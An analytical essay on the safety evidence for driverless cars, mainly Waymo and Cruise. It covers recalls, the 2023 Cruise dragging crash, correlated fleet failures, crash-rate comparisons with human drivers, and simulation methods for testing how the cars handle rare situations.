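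Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That was almost six months after the collision, whereas the school bus fix took eight weeks from the first known case. The recall followed on 19 November, the same day as the closed-lane recall, and also covered 4,488 cars. It is too early to know whether this fix will last.

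### The Cruise crash

All of these situations are familiar to experienced drivers. The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco was truly rare.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, published notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise and General Motors. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian entered a crosswalk against the signal and paused in the lane of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside who could take over. The Cruise car braked, hit her, and stopped.

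The Cruise car then started moving again, because Cruise had programmed its cars to look for a safe place to pull over after a collision. It drove about 20 feet with the pedestrian trapped underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. It could have gone as far as 100 feet, but it stopped early because one wheel was spinning against her leg and the system wrongly attributed the difference in wheel speeds to a failed sensor.

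Remote assistance didn't help because the car had already moved one or two car lengths before it connected to the staff. A person in the driver's seat could have kept a foot on the brake.

Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another one. It is the wrong response when somebody is under the car, but hardly any driver experiences that in a lifetime. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles, about as far as six people drive in their lifetimes, and this was the first time a pedestrian had been injured.

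The problem did not show up in Cruise's excellent disengagement figures from late 2020 and 2021. The same collision in a test car might not have exposed it either, because a safety driver who had just hit someone would almost certainly have kept the car still, and the car would not have tried to pull over. Cruise would have reported a crash and perhaps a disengagement, but to find the fault, its engineers would have had to ask what the car would have done next.

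Cruise recalled 950 of its systems in November 2023. The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because it believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise has since lost its permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to a California State Assembly paper, so its correction was never tested in regular driverless service in California.

### When a whole fleet fails together

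In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stalled at the dark signals at the same time. Most drivers have met a dark signal and know to treat the junction as an all-way stop. A blackout that darkens lights across a city is much rarer, and this one showed that many cars can fail at once, which a rate per mile doesn't capture.

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently. If one driver in a hundred gets stuck at a confusing junction, the other 99 get through and traffic keeps moving. Cars that run the same software tend to fail in the same circumstances. Suppose each of 500 cars has a 1% chance of stalling on any given evening. If the stalls are independent, about five cars stall each evening, and more than 15 almost never do. But the chance is also 1% if no cars stall on 99 evenings and all 500 stall on the hundredth. Both cases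 average five stalls per evening and give the same yearly total, but a fire engine can get around five stalled cars scattered over a city much more easily than 500.

Cars can also fail together because they share remote assistants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars rely on ten assistants, who each take 30 seconds per request and can together answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal evening, each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour, and no car waits long. During a blackout, each car needs help at every dark signal, or once for every six minutes of driving. The assistants can't answer any faster, so each car gets help about every 50 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and spends most of the other 44 blocking the road.

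In this example, every car behaves as it would at a single dark signal on a quiet night. An engineer who tested one car at one junction would see it pause for half a minute and continue, and would reasonably record a success, because the failure appears only at the level of the fleet.

The closed-lane incidents show a similar pattern. Of the 24 known cases, 15 occurred on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Several cars probably reached the same closure and did the same thing.

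This also weakens the statistics in the previous section, which assumed that encounters were independent. Statisticians have a standard correction for results that come in clusters. If the outcomes of any two encounters in a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ encounters contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose that a fleet gets through 300 dark signals in one blackout without a failure. The rule of three would put their failure rate below 1%. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 encounters are worth about ten, and the limit rises to roughly 26%. A blackout on another night, in another district, would add much more information than another 300 signals on the same evening.

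Shared software also lets engineers send a working repair to every car, including those that have never met the problem. Waymo corrected the school bus fault in 3,067 cars within 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. But the fault had also reached the fleet through a software update.

### The cars often detected the problem

Waymo wrote in 2019 that its cars were getting better at "recognizing and handling" situations. In several of these cases, the cars recognized the situation but then made the wrong decision about what to do. The system detected the flood water, many of the cars stopped for the school bus, and the car at the junction obeyed the officer's first signal.

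Several of those mistakes arose where two sensible aims conflicted. A car should stay stopped for a school bus but also avoid holding up buses, and it should keep out of closed lanes but also steer away from hazards. Cruise's car was right to stop after the collision, but it then tried to clear the lane. Each aim is nearly always harmless on its own, so engineers get few chances in ordinary traffic to see what happens when two conflict.

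The number of possible conflicts between aims also grows much faster than the number of aims. Ten aims make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. These figures are only an illustration, since modern driving software isn't a list of rules, but they help explain how a change to Waymo's predictions could make its cars behave wrongly around school buses. The change affected how often another aim overrode the rule about stopping, even though the engineers hadn't changed the rule itself.

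This weakens the argument that general improvement carries over to rare situations. Better detection probably does carry over, but a good balance between conflicting aims may not, because it has to suit the particular combination of aims, which the cars may never have met before.

Most of these failures also happened in infrequent situations. Waymo was already preparing its cars for school buses and construction zones in 2017, but they still had trouble with both in 2025 and 2026, after hundreds of engineers had spent years on the problem. It would be surprising if the cars coped much better with situations nobody had thought of.

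### What recalls leave out

Nobody files a report when a driverless car handles a situation properly, such as by waiting behind a school bus. Waymo's cars have driven 61.5 million miles in California since 2023, or about 77 driving lifetimes, according to the California State Assembly paper. On average, they should have met any given once-in-a-lifetime situation 77 times, if they drive where it occurs. If they regularly responded dangerously, regulators would probably have many more serious crashes in strange circumstances to investigate. That there aren't more is real evidence in Waymo's favour, but it is little help in judging how often the cars fail without harming anyone.

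The known cases are also a biased sample, because failures are more likely to be reported when a witness has a reason to complain. Schools document cars that pass their buses, and highway police notice a car that tries to overtake them. But if a car badly misjudges a skateboarder lying on his board and doesn't hit him, people outside the company may never find out. The list of recalls is therefore likely to overrepresent familiar situations, and it can't show whether the cars handle those worse than strange ones.

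A driverless car can be less likely than a person to hit anything and still drive where it shouldn't. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed lanes, and one from the hand-signal fault. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling even as these incidents accumulated.

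These cases can't settle whether Waymo was right about its cars in 2018. The flood recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of its system, with production dates from March 2022 onwards, and the school bus fault came from software written in 2025. The 2018 cars may well have handled rare situations better than the 2017 ones. But the later cases make it harder to accept a good overall record as proof that cars handle rare situations well.

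Driverless cars also have a harder job in 2026 than they did in 2018. When Waymo's 2018 fleet tested on California's roads for the state's disengagement count, someone was always ready to take over, and the fleet didn't carry passengers past freeway roadworks at night with no one in the driver's seat. Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, counted the June recall as the fleet's sixth, and two more followed in November. The number of recalls can rise even as the driving improves, because the cars are taking on harder conditions. Waymo expected more disengagements whenever it entered new territory for the same reason.

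## Do lower crash rates show that rare situations are handled better?

Waymo still uses an overall rate as evidence that its cars handle difficult situations, though it now uses crashes instead of disengagements. On its safety data page, Waymo considers whether driverless cars can handle everything that people face in a lifetime of driving, and argues that if its cars couldn't handle many of those situations, their crash rates "would not be so much lower than human drivers".

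This is a better argument than the one in the 2019 post, because nobody in the car can correct its mistakes and a serious crash is hard to leave out of a report. But Waymo's examples are a pedestrian who appears from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. Waymo writes that its fleet encounters such situations regularly, so although they are dangerous, they aren't edge cases.

### The figures to June 2026

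By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, or about 340 driving lifetimes. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
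| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges are calculated from those counts and account only for chance, not for errors in the human benchmark.

The most serious category shows the largest reduction but is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report records a serious injury or a death, and it marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 91%. The figures for single cities are even less reliable. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer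 than human drivers would have had no serious crashes there about 15% of the time.

Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes, relative to a human benchmark, has risen with each recent release. It was 92% for the miles to December 2025, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts at 170.7 million. It was 94% by March, at 220 million miles, and then 95%. Each figure covers all the miles driven so far, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the fleet is getting better. If the human benchmark stayed about the same, all three figures are consistent with a total of about three serious crashes, and the percentage rose because the cars drove another 100 million miles without another one. At their earlier rate, they would have averaged 1.8 serious crashes over that distance, with a 17% chance of none.

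### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to file on crashes involving automated driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2023) used these reports for a first comparison with human drivers, at 7.1 million miles. They found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, but could not draw a conclusion about minor damage because they lacked a good human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) followed up at 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Both papers were peer-reviewed, and Waymo's page uses the same methods.

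Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records wouldn't list an untouched vehicle either. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also excludes crashes that a robotaxi causes without contact, such as when it makes two other drivers swerve into each other.

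Critics can easily make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is by comparing its crash rate with the number of crashes per mile nationally instead of the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car is one crashed vehicle, so 3.3 is the right kind of figure to compare it with.

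To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then adjusts for location, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose the denser half of a city has six injury crashes per million miles and the other half has two. If local drivers split their miles evenly between the halves, they average four. A fleet that drives 80% of its miles in the denser half should be compared with a benchmark of 5.2.

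The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

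### An outside check

Waymo publishes its data for others to download, but a company that picks its own benchmark still invites suspicion. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided having to correct for unreported crashes. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and dropped about a quarter, such as those on private property. For the rest, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

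That left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range from 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The preprint is awaiting peer review, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers. However, they made their own judgements about the crashes and used a different human benchmark.

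The benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human injury rate at 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's figure to about 4.6. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues also suspect an error in the region's 2024 mileage. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco under either benchmark, by 76% in Teoh and colleagues' comparison and by 90% on Waymo's page.

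Their yearly figures bear on Waymo's 2019 claim that its cars were getting better. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, with declines in both Phoenix and San Francisco. Luck alone would produce an overall fall that large about one time in ten. Injury crashes went from six in 9 million miles to eight in 40 million, which is harder to explain by luck. This is decent evidence that Waymo's driving improved in general.

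### What the total can hide

A crash rate has a simpler formula than a disengagement rate. With $e_i$ again for how often a car meets situation $i$, and $c_i$ for the chance that a meeting ends in a crash,

$$C = \sum_i e_i \, c_i$$

This crash count doesn't depend on a safety driver's reactions or on which takeovers the company chooses to report. It covers whatever rare situations the cars met, including kinds that nobody had thought to list. Unlike a count of takeovers, it can be used to set an upper limit on the harm those situations did. In about 340 lifetimes of driving, all rare situations together led to at most three of the serious crashes that Waymo counted.

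But each situation counts only in proportion to how often it comes up. In the invented example below, human drivers and two fleets each cover 100 million miles. The totals match the injury rates on Waymo's page:

| Injury crashes | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary and infrequent situations | 370 | 66 | 46 |
| In rare situations | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| Total | 377 | 67 | 67 |

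Both fleets have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Fleet A is much safer than human drivers in rare situations, while Fleet B has three times as many crashes in them.

How strongly lower crash rates suggest better handling of rare situations depends on the share of human crashes that happen in them. If that share were above 18% for injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in rare situations, even if all 183 of Waymo's had happened in such situations. For serious crashes, the share would have to exceed about 5%, or 15% at the cautious end of the range. Nobody knows the true share, and Waymo notes that public data contain little about the circumstances of each human crash.

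The total is even weaker evidence about any single kind of situation. Suppose one driver in a hundred ever meets a certain situation, and one in ten of those drivers injures somebody. Waymo's fleet would have met it three or four times by June 2026. If its cars injured somebody every time, they would be ten times worse than people in that situation, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. The serious-crash total does rule out there being many such situations in which the cars usually hurt people badly, because it includes only three crashes.

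Even familiar types of crashes can be too few to judge. Cars meet cyclists every day, but Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo crashes with cyclists to study. They found a rate 1.19 times the human rate, with a wide range from 0.38 to 3.69. That early figure turned out to mean very little. Waymo's page, which covers over five times the mileage, reports nine crashes with injuries to cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

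The school bus and closed-lane failures hardly touch these totals, since Waymo reported no collisions from either and the comparison excludes freeways.

### Where the advantage comes from

People crash partly because they "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention", as IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). Computers don't get drunk or distracted by phones, and Waymo's biggest gains are in the kinds of crashes where that should help most. In the IIHS study, its cars ran into the back of other cars at a rate 91% below the human rate. Waymo's own page lists no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, where people would have had 54.

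Rare situations also test whether a driver can understand an unfamiliar scene. Drunk and distracted drivers raise the human crash rate in ordinary traffic, so a car can beat the average by a wide margin without understanding such a scene as well as a sober person would. Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It doesn't use crash rates for this comparison because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

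This is a reason to doubt that fewer crashes show better handling of edge cases. It doesn't undermine the safety benefit, since people crossing the road are better off if the approaching driver can't be drunk.

### Other objections to the comparison

Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Leaving freeways out of the human figures and weighting those figures by district answers much of this objection. Weather can't explain the gap, because only 5% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on wet roads, and removing all of them would barely change the human rate. Speed matters more, since at least a fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 miles per hour, where Waymo had no crashes. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of the human ones. If that is because its cars do more of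 their driving at night, when crash rates are higher, a benchmark that ignores the time of day is unfair to Waymo.

The restrictions are a bigger problem for edge cases, even if they make little difference to an average over millions of ordinary miles. The human total includes people who drove into flood water, while Waymo tries to keep its cars off flood-prone roads in storms.

Remote assistance also complicates the comparison, because we can't tell from the overall crash rate which situations the software handled alone and which a person explained to it. Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of the system's design and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. The combined crash rate of the cars and staff is what matters to a passenger. But Waymo writes that the cars ask for help in "certain challenging or uncommon situations", so the staff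 probably contribute most in rare ones.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of driverless crashes had nobody inside, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with passengers. Waymo makes the good point that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did.

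The objection about deaths still holds, because Waymo hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes and so doesn't report them separately. At the human rate in the IIHS data, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, a distance close to RAND's 275 million. Only a count of none or one would be clearly better. Companies reported no fatal crashes during the IIHS study period, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of that result over Waymo's 50 million miles. As indirect evidence, Waymo cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

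### Other companies

Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because, according to IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The institute wants regulators to require every operator to report mileage by month and place.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports, which can be done without knowing the mileage. However, a crash type can make up a larger share of the mix even if it happens less often per mile. Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's, yet Waymo has about half as many of them per mile as expected from human drivers. Their share is larger only because other types fell further.

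Cruise's mix of crashes looks worse than Waymo's in the IIHS data. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. The researchers thought the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. These differences could be due to chance, since the data covers only 41 Cruise crashes and 64 Waymo crashes.

Cruise had roughly eight crashes per million driverless miles, compared with Waymo's 1.56 in San Francisco, where Cruise did most of its driverless driving. The Cruise estimate divides 41 crashes by the little over five million miles its cars had driven by the time of the October 2023 crash, assuming all those miles were driverless. It could be well off, since the mileage and the crash count come from different sources. The two companies' disengagement rates had been much closer, within 8% of each other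 in 2019, when both still relied on safety drivers in California.

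## How can the handling of rare situations be tested directly?

A crash rate weights each situation by how often it occurs, so it contains very little information about any one rare situation. A tester can instead run the car's software through a rare situation, such as meeting a wrong-way driver, as often as she likes. This measures $m_i$, the chance that the system mishandles situation $i$, even if the situation hardly ever occurs on the road. The drawback is that someone has to choose the situations and, in most methods, simulate the people in them.

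### Replaying takeovers

Takeovers are a good source of difficult situations because in some of them a trained safety driver anticipated danger. A what-if replay simulates what the driving software would have done over the next few seconds if the human had not taken over. If the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of another road user, the simulator replaces that road user's recorded path with a modelled one. Schwall and colleagues describe a modelled driver who waits for a set response time, then brakes or swerves within human limits.

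Waymo applied this to 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with safety drivers. Those miles and another 65,000 driverless miles produced 47 contacts with other road users, of which 20 were real and 27 occurred only in simulation. Two of the real contacts would have been worse without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues counted them by their simulated outcomes, giving 18 actual and 29 simulated outcomes. The simulated outcomes were more serious, making up 13 of the 17 with at least a 10% chance of an injury and five of the eight severe enough to set off an airbag. In all eight, another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake.

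Fewer than one takeover in 1,000 led to a simulated contact, and 27 contacts occurred only in simulation, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. Most of these takeovers were routine. In California that year, Waymo reported one disengagement every 13,219 miles. The driving was different, but most of the gap between the rates probably comes from California's narrower definition of a disengagement.

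One of the simulated contacts was close to an edge case. Late at night, an oncoming car was in the Waymo vehicle's lane, and the safety driver took over. In the replay, Waymo's software detected the car, braked fully and stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If they had assumed that he would swerve, the replay might have shown no contact, even though Waymo's software would have done the same thing.

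The main weakness of replays is that the result depends on how quickly the other driver is assumed to respond. Suppose a car is following 18 metres behind a Waymo car at 34 miles per hour when the Waymo car brakes hard, and both slow at 7 metres per second squared. If the second driver responds after 1 second, he stops 3 metres short of the Waymo car. If he takes 1.5 seconds, he hits it at about 18 miles per hour. If one driver in five is that slow, the replay should count a fifth of a collision. But Waymo's published results use a single response for each case, so they count either a whole collision or none. Schwall and colleagues chose a single response for simplicity and suggested using probabilities as a future improvement.

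The simulator also applies its driver model only after it finds an overlap, so the model can remove a predicted contact but will seldom add one. If the recorded paths don't cross, the simulator counts the replay as harmless, even though a surprised driver might have swerved into someone.

Finally, the injury estimates consider only the first impact. Schwall and colleagues defend this with police records, which show that in 99% of collisions between vehicles, no later impact was worse than the first. That is reasonable for an average, but the exceptions matter for rare situations, such as the Cruise crash in San Francisco, where the car made its worst mistake after the first impact.

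### Staging conflicts

Takeovers occur only in situations that test cars happen to meet. Waymo therefore also stages conflicts in which another road user does something sudden and the car has to brake or swerve. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) briefly describes this programme. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo used it before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

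The engineers first combine types of road user, starting and ending positions, traffic signals and manoeuvres. They remove combinations that can't lead to a conflict or that fall outside the operating limits. Then they compare the rest with police crash records, dashcam footage and studies of everyday driving to see whether any known type of crash is missing.

Waymo already had a list of scenarios for suburban Chandler, Arizona, so its engineers measured how the new areas differed from Chandler. Pedestrians were eight to nine times as common. Crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as common in San Francisco, and people on scooters or skateboards passing close and fast were 17 times as common in both new areas. The engineers added scenarios that these differences made more likely, such as a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk, and somebody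 jumping out of the back of a double-parked truck.

Staff act out many of the scenarios on a closed track while a car records them with its sensors. Mannequins replace people when the risk is too great. Engineers can later change the position or speed of the recorded road users to bring them closer to a collision than anyone could safely act out. If a scenario is too dangerous or impractical for the track, for example because it needs a tram, they build it entirely in software. They then test each candidate version of the driving software on the whole set in simulation.

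#### The attentive driver

A raw count of simulated crashes would mean little, since no driver could avoid some of them. Waymo therefore puts a model of a human driver through the same conflicts. This driver is sober, always watches the hazard, and responds after

$$t = a + b\,(T_2 - T_1)$$

where $T_1$ is the moment when the surprising event begins and $T_2$ the moment when the evidence of danger is complete. Waymo fits $a$ and $b$ to recordings of real drivers. With invented values of 0.3 seconds for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, the model responds after half a second to a car whose intention to run a red light becomes obvious within 0.4 seconds. If a hazard takes 3 seconds to become obvious, it responds after 1.8 seconds.

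For its model of a human driver, Waymo simulates three reactions: braking in a straight line, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. It then keeps the one with the best outcome. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. The model also assumes the driver is always watching the road, which nobody does, so the model is better than any actual driver.

To pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model. It must meet this standard in each of 35 groups of conflicts, so a good result with turning trucks can't offset a bad one with cyclists. It must also meet it across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists. The software passed the test for San Francisco and Phoenix, which used over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist.

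Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's system passed but don't give the scores, so readers can't tell how close the result was. Waymo also sets the test's difficulty by choosing $a$. It uses a lower value, which represents a faster-reacting human driver, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for other conflicts, but it doesn't publish either value.

A pass also doesn't show how often the cars will crash, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how common they are. The engineers deliberately avoid filling the set with conflicts that the model would always or never escape, since these don't separate good drivers from bad ones. This makes sense for comparing two drivers, but the share of collisions in the set is not a risk per mile.

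The tests also cover only one kind of rare situation, in which another person acts suddenly while every sensor is working. They leave out situations without a sudden action, such as a stopped school bus, a row of cones or a flooded road. A car could therefore match the attentive driver in all 35 groups and still drive past the bus.

#### Comparing two versions

Because the list is fixed, Waymo can test this year's and last year's software on the same conflicts. Waymo needed a comparison like this to support its 2019 claim that its cars were getting better, and a disengagement rate doesn't provide one.

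Even direct tests can give unclear results. In one group of scenarios, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The earlier software braked lightly and passed close by, while the new software braked harder and earlier. The new software had more simulated collisions, but Kusano and colleagues considered its behaviour more cautious. Waymo made no changes because the new software still met the standard.

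They may have been right, because passing close to a pedestrian can be bad practice even if it succeeds every time in simulation. But the cars appeared to have become worse at handling pedestrians when judged only by the collision count, and better when judged only by the braking.

### Rerunning fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) replaced human drivers with the software in reconstructions of the Chandler crashes that Waymo still cites on its safety page. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) called the results encouraging.

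Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. Waymo obtained records for 92, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing which company would use its work. Waymo then excluded vehicles too different from its own, roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and places where the road had changed. This left 72 crashes with 91 roles to fill, 52 as the person who started the conflict and 39 as the person who had to respond.

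Waymo's software avoided every crash in the 52 cases where it replaced the driver who started the conflict. If the original driver was drunk and ran a red light, for example, the software stops at the light and no conflict arises. Preventing conflicts this way is a real benefit of computer drivers, but it isn't evidence that they can handle unusual situations.

A follow-up the next year looked only at conflicts that required emergency braking or steering. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), found 16 of these and ran the attentive-driver model through them as well:

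| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes is small, and crashes from a different decade in Chandler could have reversed it. But Waymo's software had a lower injury risk than the model in each of the 16 conflicts, which is more convincing than the totals.

In the model, a sober driver watching the road would have removed 84% of the injury risk, so most of these conflicts called for attention and quick braking. Fatal crashes are rare for any one driver, but they often arise from familiar situations, such as a left turn across traffic. A set of fatal crashes can therefore contain few unusual situations.

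The comparison also leaves out how the software drove before the emergency. Scanlon and colleagues wanted to isolate the emergency response, so the model takes over at the position and speed that Waymo's software had reached. Suppose the software approaches a crowd outside a restaurant at 30 miles per hour, where a careful person would have slowed to 15. If somebody steps out, the model also starts at 30, and both may hit that person. The result would count as a draw, even though the software made its mistake earlier, by failing to slow down for the crowd.

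### Making rare events frequent

Staged conflicts can show how a car handles a situation but not how often it will crash in traffic. A simulator with realistic traffic could estimate the crash rate, but it would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous events much more frequent in the simulation and then correcting the estimated crash rate for the increase.

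Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and that the tested software crashes in one of every 50 such cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true rate is then two crashes per million trips. A simulator that copied real traffic would need to run about 50 million trips to produce 100 crashes.

The tester now makes the cut-in happen on every second trip. In 10,000 trips there are about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Since cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as in reality, each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The 100 crashes therefore count as 0.02 crashes in 10,000 trips, or two per million, which is the correct rate. Seeing 100 crashes with cut-ins at their real frequency would take about 5,000 times as many trips.

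In general, for $n$ simulated trips,

$$\text{crash probability} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} I_k \, \frac{P(x_k)}{q(x_k)}$$

where $I_k$ is 1 if trip $k$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. $P(x_k)$ is the probability of that trip's events in real traffic, and $q(x_k)$ is their probability in the simulation.

The method works only if the simulation gives some chance to every event that could cause a crash, because weighting cannot account for events that never occur in it. The tester also has to know $P$, which is hard to measure for rare behaviour. If she assumes that dangerous cut-ins happen on one trip in 10,000 when they really happen on one in 2,000, her estimate will be five times too low, however many trips she simulates.

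#### Training the other cars to be dangerous

In real traffic, many drivers make a long series of decisions, and a trip's weight is the product of the weights for all of them. If 20 drivers each make an aggressive move that the simulation has made twice as likely, the trip's weight is about one millionth. A few trips with large weights can then dominate the result. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which long restricted the method to short scenes with few vehicles.

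In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues let the surrounding cars drive normally nearly all the time. A neural network decides when a particular car should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. The weights change only at those moments.

Training such a network is difficult because most simulated driving contains nothing dangerous to learn from, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments that were not safety-critical from the training data and joined the remaining ones together. In one demonstration, they discarded more than 99% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the same network trained on all the data did not.

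Two of the crashes it produced came from combinations of ordinary moves. In one, three cars closed in on the tested car from different sides. In the other, the tested car changed lanes to avoid a car cutting in and hit another car beside it.

The speed-up is how many times fewer tests it takes with the trained traffic to estimate the crash rate to within 30% either way, with 90% confidence. In simulated natural traffic, that estimate takes about 30 crashes. In the basic test, 400 metres of two-lane highway, the tested software crashed about once in 6 million runs, so 30 crashes took 190 million. With the trained traffic, the same precision took 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer.

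Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, occurring in one of every 310 runs. The speed-up was only a tenth of that because crashes with unequal weights provide less information than the same number of ordinary crashes. The 91,000 runs would have contained about 290 crashes, while 30 were enough in natural traffic.

The speed-up was similar in other settings, at about 2,400 times for a simulated German roundabout and 940 times for 25-kilometre highway trips. Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln with open-source driving software around two test tracks, while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that tests in natural traffic would have needed 25 million and 21 million runs. They base their highest claimed speed-up, around 100,000 times, on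 the track tests.

Feng and colleagues ran 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic and 3.15 million in trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates and the mix of crash types agreed within the precision of the tests. This is strong evidence that the method reproduces the results of simulation in natural traffic, but both sets of tests used the same model of how people drive, and nobody compared either set with crashes of that car on public roads. Liu and Feng, who both worked on this study, acknowledge elsewhere that errors in modelling other drivers make simulation differ from reality.

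Each surrounding vehicle also had only 33 possible actions: a lane change to either side and 31 levels of acceleration or braking. The study deals mainly with moving vehicles and the shape of the road, although Feng and colleagues think weather and other conditions could be added. So the method is very good at finding rare combinations of familiar moves, but a simulator limited to those 33 actions would never produce a man jumping out of a canvas bag.

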